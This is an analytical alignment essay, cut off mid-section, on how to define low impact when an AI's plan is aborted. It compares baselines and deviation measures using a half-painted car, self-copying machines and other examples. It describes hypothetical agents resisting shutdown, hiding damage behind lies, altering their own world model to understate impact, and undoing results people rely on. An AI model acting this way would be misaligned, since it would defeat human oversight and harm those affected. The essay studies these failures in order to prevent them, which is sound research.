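# What "Low Further Impact" Should Mean When an AI Plan Is Aborted

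## What it means to abort a plan, and why stopping the agent is not enough

An abortable plan is one that people can call off partway through with little total effect on the world, counting both what the AI did before the order and what it does to wind the plan up. The idea comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote it up in the spring of 2016, and belongs to AI alignment, the study of how to build AI systems that do what their makers intend. In his example, someone tells an AI to paint a car pink, and the AI begins by building microscopic machines that copy themselves and will do the painting. Before the job is finished, the person presses a button that switches the AI off. Even if the button works perfectly and the AI suspends itself to disk without resisting, the machines may carry on copying themselves and painting, because they don't need the AI to run.

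In *Abortable plans*, Yudkowsky (2016) therefore wanted a second kind of button, which tells the AI to abort and makes all the machines quietly destroy themselves. For this to work, the AI has to have designed the machines with a self-destruct mechanism before anyone gives the order. The mechanism also has to cover the copies, including copies of copies that the AI never handled. The order has to work at any moment, with "a minimum of further action" by the AI. The abort subplan is the set of actions that the AI prepares in advance and carries out when the order comes. In the car example, the subplan can be as small as one signal, since nearly all the work went into designing the machines.

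### Stopping, shutting down and aborting

Stopping an agent means having it take no further steps, while shutting it down means switching off the system itself. Aborting means giving up a plan and winding it down, which concerns the machines and the car at least as much as the AI. An AI could abort the paint job and stay on for its next order, or it could shut down and leave the job running. If the self-destruct signal has to come from the AI, shutting the AI down first removes the means of aborting the job.

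Most of the theoretical work is about shutdown. Arbital's *Shutdown problem* describes the problem as building an advanced AI that suspends itself safely when someone presses a button, and that neither objects to the button nor tries to keep people from pressing it. Arbital was a website of explanatory articles that carried much of Yudkowsky's alignment writing. The problem is hard because almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay on. For example, an AI whose goal is to bring someone coffee can't do so once it is off.

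Later work has made the problem more precise but still doesn't cover the machines. Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, requires that agents shut down when someone presses the button, not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves theorems suggesting that agents who satisfy some innocuous-looking conditions will often try to interfere with the button, even when they have to give something up to do so. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length. He shows that this, together with some other conditions, yields an agent that maximizes expected utility while ignoring how probable a long or short run is. If that works, it removes the motive to interfere with the button. But an agent could meet all three of Thornley's requirements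 while a growing population of paint machines keeps running, because none of the requirements concerns what the agent leaves behind.

Even a harmless shutdown is hard to specify. Arbital's *Shutdown utility function* looks for a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes and so determines the agent's goals) that would make a capable AI switch itself off and do nothing else. Scoring all outcomes equally would not work, because the AI's internal processes might keep running, with results that nobody has specified. Rewarding the AI for being off is not enough either, because it might build a second AI to use up all the matter in the universe so that nobody could ever switch the first one back on.

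The same entry describes an *abort* utility function as "better yet". It would have the AI safely abandon all its previous plans and actions in a low-impact way, then suspend itself with its log files intact. Yudkowsky thought this was harder than shutdown and advised working on shutdown first. Even in the ideal case, he wanted the log files to remain, because people need a record of what the AI was doing.

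Arbital's harder versions of the shutdown problem include an AI that safely aborts its plans in progress and also designs plans so that it can safely abort them. Designing for an abort is more demanding than obeying an abort order because it restricts every plan the AI makes, including those nobody calls off, while the AI only has to obey when an order comes. An AI that is willing to obey can still do little to carry out the order if it has no way to reach its machines.

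### Two readings of "low impact"

Yudkowsky's 2016 texts support two readings of how much impact may remain after an abort. One is the *net reading*, on which the partial plan and the abort subplan must together have low impact. *Abortable plans* supports this reading. It opens with plans that people can readily switch to "very low net impact" and ends with the condition that the partial plan and the abort subplan "together have minimum impact on the world." *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a list of research problems posted a week earlier, leans the same way. It describes an abortable plan, given a safe measure of low impact, as one that the AI can convert into a low-impact plan at any time and fairly quickly.

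The short description at the foot of Arbital's *Low impact*, the longer entry to which the idea belongs, suggests the other reading. The main text repeats the formula about the two parts together, but the description refers to plans "that can be undone, or switched to having low further impact." The word "further" seems to mean counting impact only from the abort onwards, which is the *further reading*. The "or" is awkward because it lets a plan qualify by meeting either condition. Yudkowsky may not have chosen the words deliberately, but the car example shows that the difference between the readings matters.

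Under the net reading, a half-painted car should end up close to how it would have been if the AI had never begun, so the pink half counts against the plan unless the abort subplan removes it. Scratches from the stripping, spilt solvent and the remains of the machines also count against the plan.

If "low further impact" covers only changes made after the abort order, the half of the car that is already pink can stay pink. The plan passes as long as the machines add no more paint, make no more copies of themselves and damage nothing as they break down. Stripping the paint would count against the plan, because it would be a new change made after the order.

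So the same repair helps a plan under one reading and hurts it under the other, and a definition that doesn't choose between them gives an AI no guidance in the most ordinary case. Neither reading is obviously right. The further reading ignores everything that happened before the order to abort, so a plan that does nearly all its damage in the first minute can easily pass. An AI judged by that standard alone has no reason to delay its irreversible steps until people have had time to object. The net reading gives it that reason, but there may be useful tasks for which every plan begins with an irreversible step, and under the net reading those tasks have no abortable plan. The net reading can also require a lot of repair work from a system that people have just told to stop, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's own wish for a minimum of further action. His definition includes both demands,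 and they conflict in the case of the half-painted car.

Cleaning up can also hide damage, as Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on Yudkowsky's later post *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* (2022). Suppose a helper breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. Christiano assumes that the owner would most like to be told, would less like the helper to sweep up the pieces in silence, and would least like to find out that the helper had bought a similar vase and lied. Yet if the lie succeeds, the owner rates the helper best, because nothing seems wrong. In Christiano's parallel example, an AI that turns itself off and shuts down its other systems does better than one that turns itself off and leaves them running. This is a reason to wind up a plan rather than merely stop the agent. Together, the two examples are also a reason not to equate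 "looks as it did before" with "low impact".

### The 2022 list

Yudkowsky returned to aborting that same year, while writing a list of principles of corrigibility (roughly, the property of an AI that lets its makers correct it or switch it off) for a collaborative online novel. Before publishing the list, he posted a challenge to readers to write a better one. He believed he had invented nearly all the principles of this kind that he knew, including low impact and "shutdownability", though he added that ideas on the level of low impact had always seemed to him easy to propose and harder to solve. In the story, a civilization called dath ilan has worked out how it would build a limited AI in an emergency, to solve one problem and do nothing else. Udell (2022) reposted the list for alignment researchers that September in *Dath Ilan's Views on Stopgap Corrigibility*.

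In Yudkowsky's entry on switching off and aborting, an abort also reaches processes that the agent has started. He describes an AI that builds an off-switch into all its designs and strategies, so that its operators can abort them one at a time or all together. His example is the enchanted broom that fills a cauldron and won't stop. A naive off-switch halts that one broom, which may by then have animated other brooms that have no switches, or built some quite different automatic device for filling cauldrons. The principle is meant to prevent both. Aborting one at a time is new compared with 2016, when Yudkowsky wrote of a single instruction to all the machines. The abort reaches these processes only because the AI has built switches into them, and Yudkowsky leaves open what the AI should do about a process that has no place for one.

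The wording of the entry also shifts. After the abort, the operators "get low impact beyond that point", which almost states the further-impact reading outright. Yudkowsky's summary of the same principle at the end of the list is looser still. It describes off-switches that operators press to reduce the impacts of machines and plans, but he doesn't state by how much. He gives no sign of having changed his mind since 2016. Most likely he never had to choose between the two readings, because they hardly differ if all you want is for the brooms to stop.

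The list does clarify another point in *Abortable plans*, which uses both "very low" and "minimum" impact. An agent can meet a limit and stop, but pursuing a minimum could lead it to keep reducing its impact. Elsewhere in the list, as Udell reproduces it, Yudkowsky warns that an AI told to reduce impact as much as possible might try to freeze the whole universe in place, or cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies so that the cure changes less. He also wants an AI that accepts an adequate solution and stops searching. "Minimum impact" is therefore best read as impact below some limit.

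### Terms for a definition

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Yudkowsky had in mind agents that follow human orders of limited scope. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes these orders as tasks that an agent can fulfil with bounded effort. This matters for aborting because an agent can be partway through a task only if the task has an end. A *plan* is the set of actions the agent intends to take to carry out an order, including what it would do if circumstances changed. The *null action* is doing nothing, or whatever stand-in for doing nothing the designers choose. They compare everything else the agent might do with it.

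That comparison needs a *baseline*, the state or course of events to which the actual outcome is compared. For an aborted plan, the baseline might be the world in which the agent never began, the world exactly as it stood when the order to abort came, or the world as it would go on from that moment if the agent did nothing more. The comparison also needs a *deviation measure*, a rule that turns the difference between outcome and baseline into a number. Researchers who study side effects use this term; *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, for example, uses it to describe a method that discourages side effects by changing the agent's reward. A baseline and a deviation measure together make an *impact measure*. Designers usually use an impact measure to penalize the agent's choices, but it can also be used afterward to judge what an aborted plan has left behind.

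The *residue* of an aborted plan is everything in the world that is different, after the abort subplan has finished, because the agent began the plan. In the car example, it includes the pink paint, the dead machines, the log files and the neighbours' memories of what happened. The *horizon* is how long after the abort we keep counting these differences. A machine that failed to self-destruct and lies dormant for a month adds almost nothing to the residue in the first hour, but may add a great deal within a year.

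The residue is never empty. A sufficiently detailed causal model, as Arbital points out, connects every action to everything, so a definition that asked for no difference at all would rule out every plan. "Low" has to mean low by some measure and up to some limit, and anyone who wants to give it that meaning has these matters to settle, roughly in this order:

1. Which baseline to use, and with it whether the changes from before the abort count.
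2. Which differences from the baseline matter, and how much. The colour of a car and the positions of the air molecules around it are both differences.
3. What to do about processes that continue without the agent, and how far off to set the horizon.
4. How to count things that are left over but idle, such as machines, copies of software, access to other people's systems, and promises.
5. What to do about information, which people and machines keep after the plan is gone.
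6. How low the limit should be, and what the agent must have ready before it starts, given that the abort subplan has to exist by then.
7. How to find out, after a real abort, whether the residue is within the limit.

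## Choosing the baseline for comparison

Whether a half-painted car counts as a small or large change depends on the state of the world it is compared with. In *Low-impact agency*, a review of the field, Naiff and Goel (2023) discuss three baselines: the state in which the agent started, the world in which it never acted, and the world in which it does nothing from now on. When a plan is aborted, another possible baseline is the world as it was when the abort order came.

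### Four baselines in words and symbols

Suppose the agent begins at hour 0 and the order to abort comes at hour $t$. We inspect the world at hour $t+h$, where $h$ is the horizon in hours. The world is in state $s_0$ at the start and state $s_t$ when the order arrives. In notation adapted from Naiff and Goel, $T_\varnothing^{k}(s)$ is the state that $s$ turns into after $k$ hours in which the agent does nothing.

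| Baseline | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| State before the plan | The world exactly as it stood when the agent began | $s_0$ |
| Initial inaction | The world as it would be at the inspection if the agent had never begun | $T_\varnothing^{t+h}(s_0)$ |
| Abort-time state | The world exactly as it stood when the order came | $s_t$ |
| Future inaction | The world as it would be at the inspection if the agent had done nothing after the order | $T_\varnothing^{h}(s_t)$ |

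The state before the plan and the state at the time of the abort can both be observed, for example by photographing the car before the job and again when the order comes. The world in which the AI never began can't be observed, and the future inaction baseline can be observed only if the AI does nothing after the order. Where chance plays a part, both inaction baselines are probability distributions over possible states.

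The net reading covers the whole plan, so it needs the initial inaction baseline or, failing that, the state before the plan. The further reading needs a comparison that starts at the abort, with either the abort-time state or future inaction as the baseline.

Much of the research on side effects uses a baseline similar to future inaction, called *stepwise inaction*. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action, or $T_\varnothing(s_{t-1})$. The idea comes from *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019). *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses this kind of comparison, building on a penalty that compares each action with a designated baseline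 action in the same state.

If the abort subplan is a single signal, stepwise inaction and future inaction are equivalent, provided that one projects both courses of events to the horizon (researchers call such projections inaction rollouts). Both compare sending the signal with not sending it. They differ when the subplan has several steps, because the stepwise baseline resets before each step, whereas the future inaction baseline branches off once, when the order is given, and so covers the subplan as a whole. Naiff and Goel point out that an agent that chooses a whole course of action at once is in effect using an initial inaction baseline that begins at that moment.

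### The half-painted car in numbers

Suppose there are 1,000 machines when the order arrives, their number doubles every hour, and 4 of the car's 8 panels are pink. For simplicity, the machines keep copying themselves without the AI but paint only while it directs them. The horizon is ten hours, and nobody else touches the car. The distance from a baseline is the difference in the number of machines plus the difference in the number of pink panels. This measure is crude because it gives a microscopic machine the same weight as a car panel, but it is good enough for comparing baselines.

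The AI can (a) stop immediately, in which case the machines multiply to $1{,}000 \times 2^{10} = 1{,}024{,}000$; (b) destroy the machines and leave the paint; or (c) destroy the machines and strip the paint.

| What the AI does | Machines after 10 hours | Pink panels | Distance from initial inaction | Distance from abort-time state | Distance from future inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Stops dead | 1,024,000 | 4 | 1,024,004 | 1,023,000 | 0 |
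| (b) Destroys the machines | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,024,000 |
| (c) Destroys them and strips the paint | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,004 | 1,024,004 |

If the baseline is future inaction, leaving the runaway machines alone counts as a perfect abort. This baseline is defined by the AI stopping, so stopping always scores zero, whatever the plan has already set in motion. Destroying the machines incurs a penalty, which grows with the danger they pose. With a horizon of 20 hours instead of ten, the penalty for pressing the self-destruct button would be more than a billion. An AI judged this way would also have no reason to build the button.

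Using the abort-time state as the baseline at least rules out the runaway. But destroying the machines then scores 1,000, while having the AI tell them to stop copying and stay where they are, an option not in the table, scores zero. Under that option, there are still 1,000 machines and four pink panels ten hours later, as there were when the abort was ordered. Against initial inaction, it scores 1,004. It might be acceptable as a first emergency step, but it's a poor final outcome because a thousand working machines remain in the paintwork. Counting only increases would remove the penalty for destroying the machines, but that would change the deviation measure, not the baseline.

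A similar problem affects the AI itself. Commenting on Victoria Krakovna's LessWrong post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020), Alex Turner liked the idea of using the current state as a baseline but thought it would give the agent strong reasons to avoid being shut down. In the current state the agent is running and able to stay on, so if the deviation measure is based on what the agent can achieve, letting people switch it off is an enormous change. Anyone who wants the AI to suspend itself after the abort would have to exempt the suspension from the comparison.

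Only the initial inaction baseline ranks the three options as most people would, at least if stripping the paint does no damage of its own. Under this baseline, (b) and (c) differ only slightly. The AI could leave the paint alone if the limit on the residue were 10, but not if it were 3.

### Interference

In the example, only the AI changes anything, so scores measured against the state before the plan would be the same as those measured against initial inaction. Suppose instead that the owner booked a garage weeks ago to paint one of the other panels pink, and that the garage does so a few hours after the abort. That panel would be pink even if the AI had never begun, so it adds nothing to the distance from initial inaction, but it adds 1 to the distance from the state before the plan. The AI could eliminate that added distance by stripping off the garage's paint or turning the painter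 away. Using the state at the time of the abort as the baseline creates the same incentive, because the panel wasn't pink then.

*Interference* means keeping the world at the baseline by preventing changes that the agent didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a restaurant that serves sushi on a conveyor belt. A hungry person waits at the end of the belt, and the agent's only task is to cross the room. Because eating a dish is irreversible, an agent whose impact is measured against the starting state has a reason to take the sushi away before the person eats it.

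On a larger scale, this becomes what Yudkowsky warned about, an incentive to freeze the world. The world keeps changing after any snapshot, so an agent compared with a snapshot has more change to prevent every day. Naiff and Goel drop the initial state baseline for this reason, and the abort-time state should be dropped too if the horizon is long. But over ten minutes in a locked workshop, a snapshot may be nearly as good as initial inaction and much easier to check.

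Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, define the incentive exactly. They remove the agent's reward for its task, leaving only the reward for avoiding side effects. Let $\pi'$ be a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, and let $W_\pi(s_0)$ be the total reward, with later rewards counting for less, that an agent expects to collect from the start by following some policy $\pi$. There is an interference incentive if, for some $\pi$,

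$$W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0).$$

An agent with no task would still have an incentive to act. The paper proves that its own method, which runs the baseline policy from the start, avoids this incentive in deterministic environments.

An aborted agent is nearly in the situation this definition describes, because it has no task left after the order. The difference is that it starts from $s_t$ rather than $s_0$. An agent compared with initial inaction has no reason to act at $s_0$, but it does at $s_t$, because 1,000 machines now exist that otherwise would not. If the world is deterministic and the agent predicts it correctly, the agent caused every difference it has to remove, either directly or through people's reactions.

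### Offsetting

*Offsetting* means cancelling earlier effects to bring the world back towards the baseline. Researchers mostly discuss it as a fault. In the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. An agent whose penalty is measured against initial inaction therefore saves the vase, collects the reward and puts the vase back on the belt. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that cures a patient's cancer and then makes sure the patient dies has the same structure. Stepwise inaction removes the incentive to offset, because the agent incurs the penalty once, when it moves the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back.

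A stepwise comparison also removes the incentive to clean up. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside the house. The agent incurs a penalty for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so a stepwise comparison gives the agent no reason to close the door. A comparison with initial inaction does give it a reason, because the vase would be intact if the agent had never acted.

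Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, use the two examples to work out when offsetting is desirable. (An impact regularizer is an impact measure used as a penalty.) Opening the door is only a means of getting to the shop, and closing it afterwards does not harm the task. The intact vase on the conveyor belt is a consequence of completing the task, and is presumably why someone wanted the task done. They propose drawing a causal graph, identifying the goal state, and forbidding the agent to interfere with anything downstream of it. The agent could offset everything else.

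This makes an abort look like the easy case. Someone who calls off a plan no longer wants its result, so there should be no wanted consequences to protect. If the AI never reached the goal, the goal has had no effects, and everything the AI has done so far is only a means, so it may close every door and destroy every machine. In the cancer case, an AI that aborts before treating anybody can return the drugs and cancel the appointments, and nobody has to die to make the world look as it would have without the plan.

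I think the argument is right about plans that produce nothing of value until the end. But many plans produce their results gradually. Suppose an AI is treating 100 patients and has cured 40 of them when it is ordered to abort. If the baseline is initial inaction, the 40 recoveries count as differences to remove, and the AI would remove them by making the patients ill again. Whoever gave the order almost certainly meant that the AI should treat no more patients. Lindner and colleagues say that extending their causal rule to tasks without a distinct goal state is an open problem, and it remains open when a plan is aborted. Even painting the car can produce value before the end, because the owner may prefer four pink panels to four stripped ones. The AI can't tell from the order to abort which of the finished parts people still want.

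As a possible remedy, Vika suggests keeping the initial inaction baseline, allowing all offsetting, and rewarding the agent in every state in which the task remains done. An agent that earns a reward for as long as the vase is safe has no reason to put it back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that a reward large enough to protect the result may also be large enough to make the agent ignore the result's bad side effects. They add that the agent would have a new reason to prevent its own shutdown, since the reward continues after the task is complete. This second objection is more serious when a plan is aborted. An AI that keeps earning a reward for four pink panels has a reason to resist an abort order that might lead someone to strip them. If the order cancels the reward, as it would have to, the 40 cured patients lose their protection just when they need it.

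Vika also describes a hybrid baseline, which restarts from the current state whenever the agent receives a reward for its task. This would solve the problem of the patients by protecting finished parts. If the AI earns a reward for each panel, the pink paint is part of the baseline after the fourth panel, so stripping it counts as a change. But the baseline then also includes the machines that exist at that moment and all the copies they will go on to make, which brings back the problem of the open door. Vika would therefore penalize delayed effects at each restart. That might discourage the AI from using such machines at all, but once it has incurred the penalty, it has no further reason to destroy them.

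Offsetting can also cancel the wrong thing. If the measure counts pink panels in the street, the AI can get back to the baseline by stripping four panels from a neighbour's pink car. A rule that allows offsetting must therefore let the AI cancel only its own effects, and only on the things it affected.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

All the inaction baselines assume that we know what doing nothing means and that it is a sensible standard. Lindner and colleagues reject the second assumption. They want the baseline to represent a safe course of action, and inaction can be disastrous for an agent that must keep control of something. If an AI driving on a motorway does nothing, the car will probably crash. The problem is worst for stepwise inaction, which starts from the agent's most recent state, but they think it can also affect initial inaction. For example, if the AI takes over from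 a human driver, the car is already moving in the starting state.

In the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues, the baseline is instead meant to represent what happens by default, whether or not that is safe. It is meant to filter out bad outcomes that the agent didn't cause, so that the agent gains nothing by interfering with them. For example, a death that would have happened even if the AI had never been deployed is not part of the AI's impact.

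That defence works for initial inaction, as long as we define "never begun" early enough. In the motorway example, the right baseline is the human driver keeping the wheel, which is not dangerous. The baseline includes a crash only if it starts after the AI has taken over and has the AI do nothing from then on. So the baseline for an aborted plan should branch off before the AI takes control of anything and before anyone starts to depend on it.

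The defence fails for a future-inaction baseline at an abort, because what happens by default after the order is largely the agent's own work. A filter meant to exclude things the agent didn't cause will then also exclude the machines, the moving car and whatever else the agent left running. Krakovna and colleagues gave an example of this leniency in 2018. On a winding road, doing nothing always leads to a crash, so an agent compared with that outcome incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

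The same examples show why people can't abort a plan simply by ordering the agent to do nothing. A driving AI needs an abort subplan that pulls the car over, which takes more action than stopping immediately, perhaps a minute or two of careful driving. Yudkowsky's "minimum of further action" can therefore only mean the least action needed to end the plan safely.

### The case against initial inaction

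Initial inaction is the best of the baselines compared, but it has serious problems. The first is that someone has to estimate it. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, define their baseline as the world given that the AI was never successfully turned on. To make this a real possibility, they imagine the AI's activation signal passing along a wire through an unstable gas, with a tiny chance of being interrupted. If $X$ is the event that the signal gets through, low impact means that the world given $X$ is not too different from the world given $\neg X$. They admit that if the signal failed, people would probably try again.

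For an aborted plan, the definition of the initial inaction baseline has to say why the AI didn't begin, because the reason can change how the outcomes rank. If the AI had never begun to paint the car, the owner might have repeated the order, or given up and taken the car to a garage, depending on the reason. If the garage had finished within the ten hours, the baseline would contain no machines and eight pink panels. Destroying the machines and leaving the paint would then score 4 and stripping the paint would score 8, which reverses the ranking of (b) and (c). I think the most natural choice for an abort is that the person withdrew the order just before the AI took its first step, because the owner in the baseline has then changed their mind, as the real owner has.

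Even with that settled, the estimate comes from a model of the world, usually the AI's own. Naiff and Goel point out that this gives the AI an incentive to change its model so that it "believes" its impact is low. An AI that wants to leave the pink panels alone needs only to conclude that the owner would have had them painted anyway. The AI must also keep a record of when it began and what the world was like then, which a stepwise comparison doesn't require.

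The estimate gets worse the longer the plan runs, because small disturbances grow. Naiff and Goel give the example of lifting a finger, which might change the weather enough to delay a conception by seconds, so that a different person is born. After a year, the world in which the AI never began differs from ours in countless ways that nobody intended or could have predicted. An agent could not reliably restore that world in detail, because nobody can know what those details would have been.

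Armstrong and Levinstein respond by comparing probabilities. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. They don't want to call this high impact, because nobody could have predicted it and many other small things could have swung the vote. Lindner and colleagues suggest turning this idea into a penalty on the difference between two probability distributions over states, one given the agent's actions and one given the baseline actions, averaged over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. As of 2021, they knew of no implementation.

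This keeps us from counting ordinary variation in the weather as an effect of an aborted plan. But the range of things that might have happened to one particular car also widens with time. After five years without the AI, the owner might have resprayed it, crashed it or sold it. If we knew only that range, hardly any state of the car would be surprising, and we could miss real damage. We still have to trace what the AI and its machines did to the car.

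The most serious objection is that other people act on partial results. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes can do severe harm for this reason. Suppose an AI building a dam puts up a temporary footbridge for the work. Two years later people call off the dam, but by then a village school has opened on the far side of the river. If the AI had never begun, neither the bridge nor the school would exist. Removing the bridge would leave the children without a way across, yet it would bring the world closer to that baseline, and closing the school would bring it closer still.

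Here initial inaction fails as a guide to action even if the AI estimates it perfectly. It correctly identifies what the plan changed, but the AI goes wrong if it treats every such change as something to reverse. Naiff and Goel make a related distinction between recent and old effects. They think some incentive to offset recent effects is desirable, as with the door, but worry much more about offsetting old ones. Their worry hardly applies to the pink car, where the order might come within the hour, but it may be decisive for the dam.

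### One baseline for the residue and another for the clean-up

One possible solution is to use separate baselines for the residue and for the damage done by the abort subplan itself. The residue is compared with initial inaction. The subplan's damage needs its own measure, because otherwise an AI could clean up carelessly and cause as much damage as the allowance for residue permits.

Future inaction is a natural baseline for that second measure, since it shows what would have happened without the clean-up. Used alone it would again penalize the AI for destroying the machines. The rule therefore has to ignore changes that bring the world closer to initial inaction and count only those that take it further away. Take anything we decide to count, such as machines or panels. Let $x$ be its amount at the inspection, $b$ its amount under initial inaction and $f$ its amount under future inaction.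 Then

$$\text{residue} = |x-b|, \qquad \text{damage by the clean-up} = \max\bigl(0,\; |x-b|-|f-b|\bigr),$$

and we add up each of these over everything that counts. Designers set one limit for the total residue and a lower limit for the total damage.

Suppose that stripping the paint also spills solvent and kills six square metres of lawn, and that each square metre counts as one point. The limit is 10 for the residue and 3 for the damage. Stopping immediately does no damage by this measure but leaves a residue of 1,024,004, so it fails. Destroying the machines leaves a residue of 4 and does no damage, so it passes. Destroying the machines and stripping the paint leaves a residue of 6, which would pass under the residue limit alone, but it does 6 points of damage, so it fails.

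Each part makes up for some of the other's weaknesses. If the runaway machines would have destroyed the same patch of lawn anyway, $f$ is 6 and the clean-up does no damage by this measure, just as the spilt coffee didn't count on the winding road. But the dead grass still counts towards the residue. Counting it also limits what an AI could gain by building machines so destructive that any clean-up looks harmless by comparison.

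The combined rule doesn't protect the footbridge or the 40 cured patients. Removing the bridge brings the world closer to initial inaction, so it lowers the residue and doesn't count as damage. Both cases need an exception for changes that other people have come to rely on or still want. For those changes, the AI should compare its clean-up with future inaction alone, so that removing the bridge counts as damage. The bridge should still count as part of the residue because the plan put it there, and people might have to accept that a two-year-old plan can no longer end with a low total.

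I don't see how to state that exception without asking what people want. In simple cases, a time limit could stand in for it. The AI might reverse its own changes from the past day freely but need permission to reverse anything older. But that rule would let the AI undo a cure it gave a patient the same afternoon, and would make it ask before removing a stack of bricks that had lain in a field for years without anyone coming to depend on it.

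## Choosing which differences count as impact

Once the baseline is settled, someone still has to decide which differences from it to count. Suppose the owner cancels the paint job and the AI shuts it down, leaving three things behind. Four of the car's eight panels are pink. A box on a workshop shelf holds 1,000 intact machines, all switched off. A text file contains a password that a paint supplier issued for this job, which still works on the supplier's ordering system. None of this would be there if the AI had never begun. On reflection, the owner would probably worry most about the password and least about the paint, but several standard measures of deviation reverse that order or give all three the same score.

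Researchers designed most of these measures to guide an agent while it works. In the setup that Krakovna and colleagues use, the agent receives at each step

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}),$$

where $r$ is the reward for the task, $d$ is the deviation of the actual state $s$ from the baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. An agent making an omelette may break eggs, because the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty. If someone calls off the omelette, the broken eggs remain but there is no longer a reward to set against them. The deviation measure alone then has to rank everything the agent might do next, so its faults matter more than they did during the task.

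### Distance between features

The simplest measure adds up differences in chosen features of the world:

$$d(s;s') = \sum_i w_i\,\lvert \phi_i(s)-\phi_i(s')\rvert.$$

Here $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of feature $i$ in state $s$, such as the number of pink panels, and $w_i$ is its weight. With equal weights, the car scores 4 and the box scores 1,000. The password scores 0 unless someone has made valid passwords a feature. Lowering the weight of a machine to 0.001 reduces the box's score to 1, but a thousand running machines would then also score 1 unless "running" is a separate feature.

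The physical size of what an aborted plan leaves behind is a poor guide to what someone could do with it. Designers could try to avoid the list by adding up how far every atom is from where it would otherwise have been, but this measure would rate painting a single panel as a far larger impact than saving a password, which changes only a few bits on a disk.

A list of features can still work for a familiar job in a closed garage. Krakovna and colleagues mention a method by Zhang and others in which the agent may change some features freely and a rule determines when it should ask a supervisor about the others. Krakovna and colleagues don't consider such methods general, because people have to supply the features. An abort adds another difficulty, because people write the list before the plan starts, but the residue includes whatever the AI invented along the way.

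### Relative reachability

Another approach is to count what has become harder or impossible to bring about. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\bigr].$$

$N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps the agent takes to get from $x$ to $y$ under policy $\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over random outcomes. The discount factor $\gamma_r$ is at most 1. If it is below 1, a state counts as less reachable the longer it takes to get there. If it is 1, only the probability of ever getting there matters.

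The simplest measure built on this is unreachability, $1-R(s;s')$, which is high when the agent can't easily return to the baseline. Relative reachability looks at every possible state $z$ instead:

$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{z}\max\bigl(R(s';z)-R(s;z),\,0\bigr),$$

where $|\mathcal S|$ is the number of states. Taking the maximum with 0, which the paper calls truncation, means that lost options count and new options don't.

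If we consider only the car, and each panel is either pink or its original colour, there are $2^8 = 256$ patterns. Suppose nobody can restore the original colour, and let $\gamma_r = 1$. The agent could reach all 256 patterns from the untouched car. If one panel is permanently pink, the agent can reach only 128, so the score is $128/256 = 0.5$. If four panels are permanently pink, the agent can reach only 16, so the score is $240/256$, or about 0.94. Unreachability is 1 in both cases, so penalising it would give an AI that has already turned one panel pink no reason to leave the others alone.

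But if the agent can strip a panel in one step, the half-painted car scores exactly 0 with $\gamma_r = 1$ and about 0.007 with $\gamma_r = 0.99$, a value the paper uses in its experiments. These scores depend on what the agent could do under the best possible policy, even if nobody follows it. The owner may be unable to afford the work, and the car may stay half pink until it is scrapped.

For delayed effects, the paper averages reachability over a predicted future in which the agent does nothing. The score would be lower if a garage were about to strip the car. But if nobody ever strips it, the score is 0.007 at every moment, and so is the average. Relative reachability therefore gives almost no weight to harm that could be reversed but never will be. This is a serious fault in a measure for aborted plans, because the abort may switch off the only agent that could have made the repair.

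Counting only what the agent can reach after it is off doesn't help, because it can then reach only the state it is already in. Compared with a world in which the agent is idle but still on, the half-painted car and a car that the AI has stripped perfectly both score about 0.96. If the agent is off in both worlds, the half-painted car scores $1/256$, as would a car with one pink panel or eight.

The box and the password score 0 as long as the agent could throw away the box and cancel the password, because they give the agent new options, which truncation doesn't count. The absolute difference would count them.

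A better measure for an aborted plan would replace the agent's best policy with what people are likely to do. If the owner will almost certainly never have the paint stripped, the car's original colour should count as nearly lost. This requires forecasting human behaviour, which is less tidy than taking a maximum over policies, but without a forecast we can't tell a lasting change from a brief one.

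### Attainable utility preservation

Alex Turner's proposal replaces states with goals. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he starts from the idea that a bad impact is a decrease in our ability to achieve our goals, and drops "bad" to get a definition of impact in general. On this view, painting a car pink has a low impact because it leaves most other things as achievable as before. Covering the universe with pink cars has a high impact because little else is possible afterwards. In the notation of Krakovna and colleagues, the measure is

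$$d_{AU}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal G|}\sum_{g\in\mathcal G}\lvert V_g(s')-V_g(s)\rvert.$$

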